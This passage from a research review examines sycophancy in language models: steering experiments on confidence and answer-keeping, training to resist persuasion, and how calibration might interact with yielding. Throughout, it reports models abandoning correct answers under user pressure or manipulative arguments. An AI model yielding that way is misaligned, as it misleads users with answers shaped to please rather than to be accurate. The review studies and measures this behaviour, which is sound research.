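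The researchers then used a mediation analysis to divide the effect among the possible routes by which it worked. One was a change in confidence, which they measured as the shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer. Another was a change in the model's decision rule, meaning how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26.2% to the change in the rule.

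This division is less informative than it looks because Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every answer. The proposed cause was a change in the difference between those probabilities, so it was almost certain to account for much of the outcome. The researchers also built the steering vector from answers that were much more probable than abstaining and answers that were only slightly more probable. The experiment is strong evidence that these activations affect whether Gemma answers, but the vector might represent a readiness to answer rather than confidence that a particular answer is right.

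Abstaining also differs from giving in to a challenge, and nobody disagreed with Gemma or suggested another answer. Suppose its scores are 5 for answer A, 4 for answer B and 5.5 for abstaining. If steering adds 1 to both answers, Gemma will choose A instead of abstaining. But A still leads B by 1, so a user arguing for B would have to change the scores by as much as before to move Gemma from A to B.

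Kumaran gave models a choice between submitting an earlier answer and abstaining, which is closer to standing by an answer. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction associated with stated confidence shifted this choice. This suggests that stated confidence and willingness to commit share an internal basis. Again, though, no user objected to the answer.

Confidence also affects whether a model rechecks its own work. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its written reasoning, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then built a steering vector from the activations behind high and low ratings. Adding this vector just after a proposed answer made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points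 less likely to be a word like "Wait" or "But", while subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely.

When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the vector through the rest of the reasoning, the models proposed about four fewer additional answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Without steering, higher ratings correlated only weakly with stopping (0.15), so confidence can influence behaviour even when it predicts it poorly. In 84 to 89% of the reasoning traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, so the vector mostly changed how long a model checked its answer rather than which answer it chose.

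### Steering whether a model keeps its answer

Lee did measure flips after a challenge, but the steering vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was about to keep a right answer and when it was about to abandon one, rather than a vector for confidence. Lee read these activations after the user's bare challenge and before the model replied.

With the vector added, Qwen3-4B abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1%. It also corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%, so accuracy stayed the same. Random vectors of the same size had no systematic effect. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B, and in OLMo-2 7B it worked no better than a random vector.

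Lee then tried applying the vector only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points if the classifier had made no mistakes. A classifier reliable enough to protect only right answers could also be used to fix many of the wrong ones.

The Qwen models had to answer immediately in these steering tests, which may exaggerate the link between keeping right answers and keeping wrong ones. In a separate test, Lee trained a classifier to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier improved predictions when the model's reply was cut short, but added nothing beyond what confidence already provided when the model had room to finish its reasoning.

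None of these experiments raises a model's confidence in an answer and then challenges that answer. Such an experiment would derive a confidence vector without using any challenges, steer the model with it before the user objects, and measure flips among both right and wrong answers. It would also check whether steering had changed the margin between the model's answer and the user's suggested answer. Researchers could start with the separate prompts for answering a question and stating confidence in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), and use them to look for a direction that changes confidence without changing the model's answer.

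### Training models to resist

Huang, Kwak and An also trained their six models to resist persuasion. For each model, they collected conversations in which it had abandoned a correct answer. They used 400 of these to train the model to recognise persuasive tactics and keep its answer, and tested it on 100 others. For comparison, they instructed the original models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments." The table shows the resistance scores.

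| Model | Original | With the instruction | After training | After training, with confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 30.5% |

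Training worked very well for GPT-4o mini and clearly helped Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-72B, but had almost no effect on the other three models. For the two Llama models, a one-sentence instruction worked better than training. Part of the difference may come from the training method, since GPT-4o mini was trained through OpenAI's own service and the rest with a technique that needs less compute.

Some scores overstate the benefit because questions the model got wrong before any persuasion automatically count as resistance. When the trained Mistral also rated its confidence, it initially answered only 79% of questions correctly. The other 21% counted as resistance, so its score of 51.2% means it kept only about 38% of its right answers. This scoring does not explain GPT-4o mini's result, because that model started with 94% of its answers right and lost fewer than 2% of them.

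A larger problem is that the user was always wrong in these conversations, so a model that repeated its first answer whatever the user said would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't distinguish whether GPT-4o mini learned to recognise manipulation or became stubborn.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

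Each model trained on pairs of replies, one to favour and one to avoid. Some training taught the models only to withstand pressure, some only to accept evidence, and some to do both. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. "Yielding" is the share of right answers the model gave up under pressure, and "updating" is the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading the note.

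| Questions | Yielding, pressure training only | Updating, pressure training only | Yielding, combined training | Updating, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training against pressure made Llama much worse at accepting evidence in fact-checking and mathematics, but not on the other two question sets. Across all four models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 model and question set pairs. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to accept evidence, either from a reference note or when the user presented the same evidence as their own view. Some of these losses were large, but others were only one to three points. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure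 best before training, yielded more often afterwards on all four sets.

Combined training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases, so the trade-off is common but sometimes avoidable, at least in small models. But Ma and colleagues used only notes that supported the right answer, so a model could score well on updating by following any note it was given. A full test would also need misleading notes.

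Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding and updating conflict because they rely on the same parts of the network. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model. The average changes in activation for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

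That similarity is weak evidence on its own. Ma and colleagues measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity could come simply from receiving another message. Lee obtained a cosine of 0.785 in a comparable analysis, but withdrew the result after finding that randomly shuffled labels produced values between 0.6 and 0.9. When Ma and colleagues removed the overlap between the two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The two behaviours therefore seem at least partly separable, but this method doesn't yet control them separately in a reliable way.

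### Would better calibration weaken resistance?

Post-training greatly widens the margins of right answers, and De Marez and colleagues suggested that reducing overconfidence might undo some of the protection this provides. The effect would depend on how a developer reduces overconfidence. For example, if three right answers have margins of 2, 4 and 8, a user's claim with a push of 3 flips only the first. If training halves the margins but leaves the push at 3, the claim flips the first two.

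Temperature scaling doesn't make a model easier to sway, because it shrinks the margin between answers and the effect of pressure on that margin by the same proportion. Further training could, because it can change the two by different amounts. But training could also improve calibration by lowering confidence mainly in wrong answers, which would make errors easier to correct without making right answers easier to overturn.

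There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the reverse effect by rewarding a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The resulting model's probabilities needed a larger correction than those of the original model or a model given neutral training. This suggests that training a model to agree can damage its calibration, but it doesn't show that training a model to be better calibrated would make it agree more.

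The training experiments on resistance also don't show whether calibration training would make a model less resistant, because their main results are flip rates. GPT-4o mini's improvement could have come from larger margins, in which case calibration training might reverse it, or from smaller pushes, in which case it might not. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model for calibration and measure its margins and pushes on the same questions before and after training.

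More flips would not necessarily make the calibrated model worse, since some of them would be corrections. Lee gives a simple formula for the net effect of a challenge. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

For example, a model that starts at 80% accuracy, corrects 30% of its errors and abandons 5% of its right answers gains 2 percentage points. If calibration training raised those rates to 40% and 10%, the gain would disappear, because the model has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the same change would raise the gain from 12.5 to 15 points. The same training could therefore harm a model on questions it usually gets right and help it on questions it often gets wrong.
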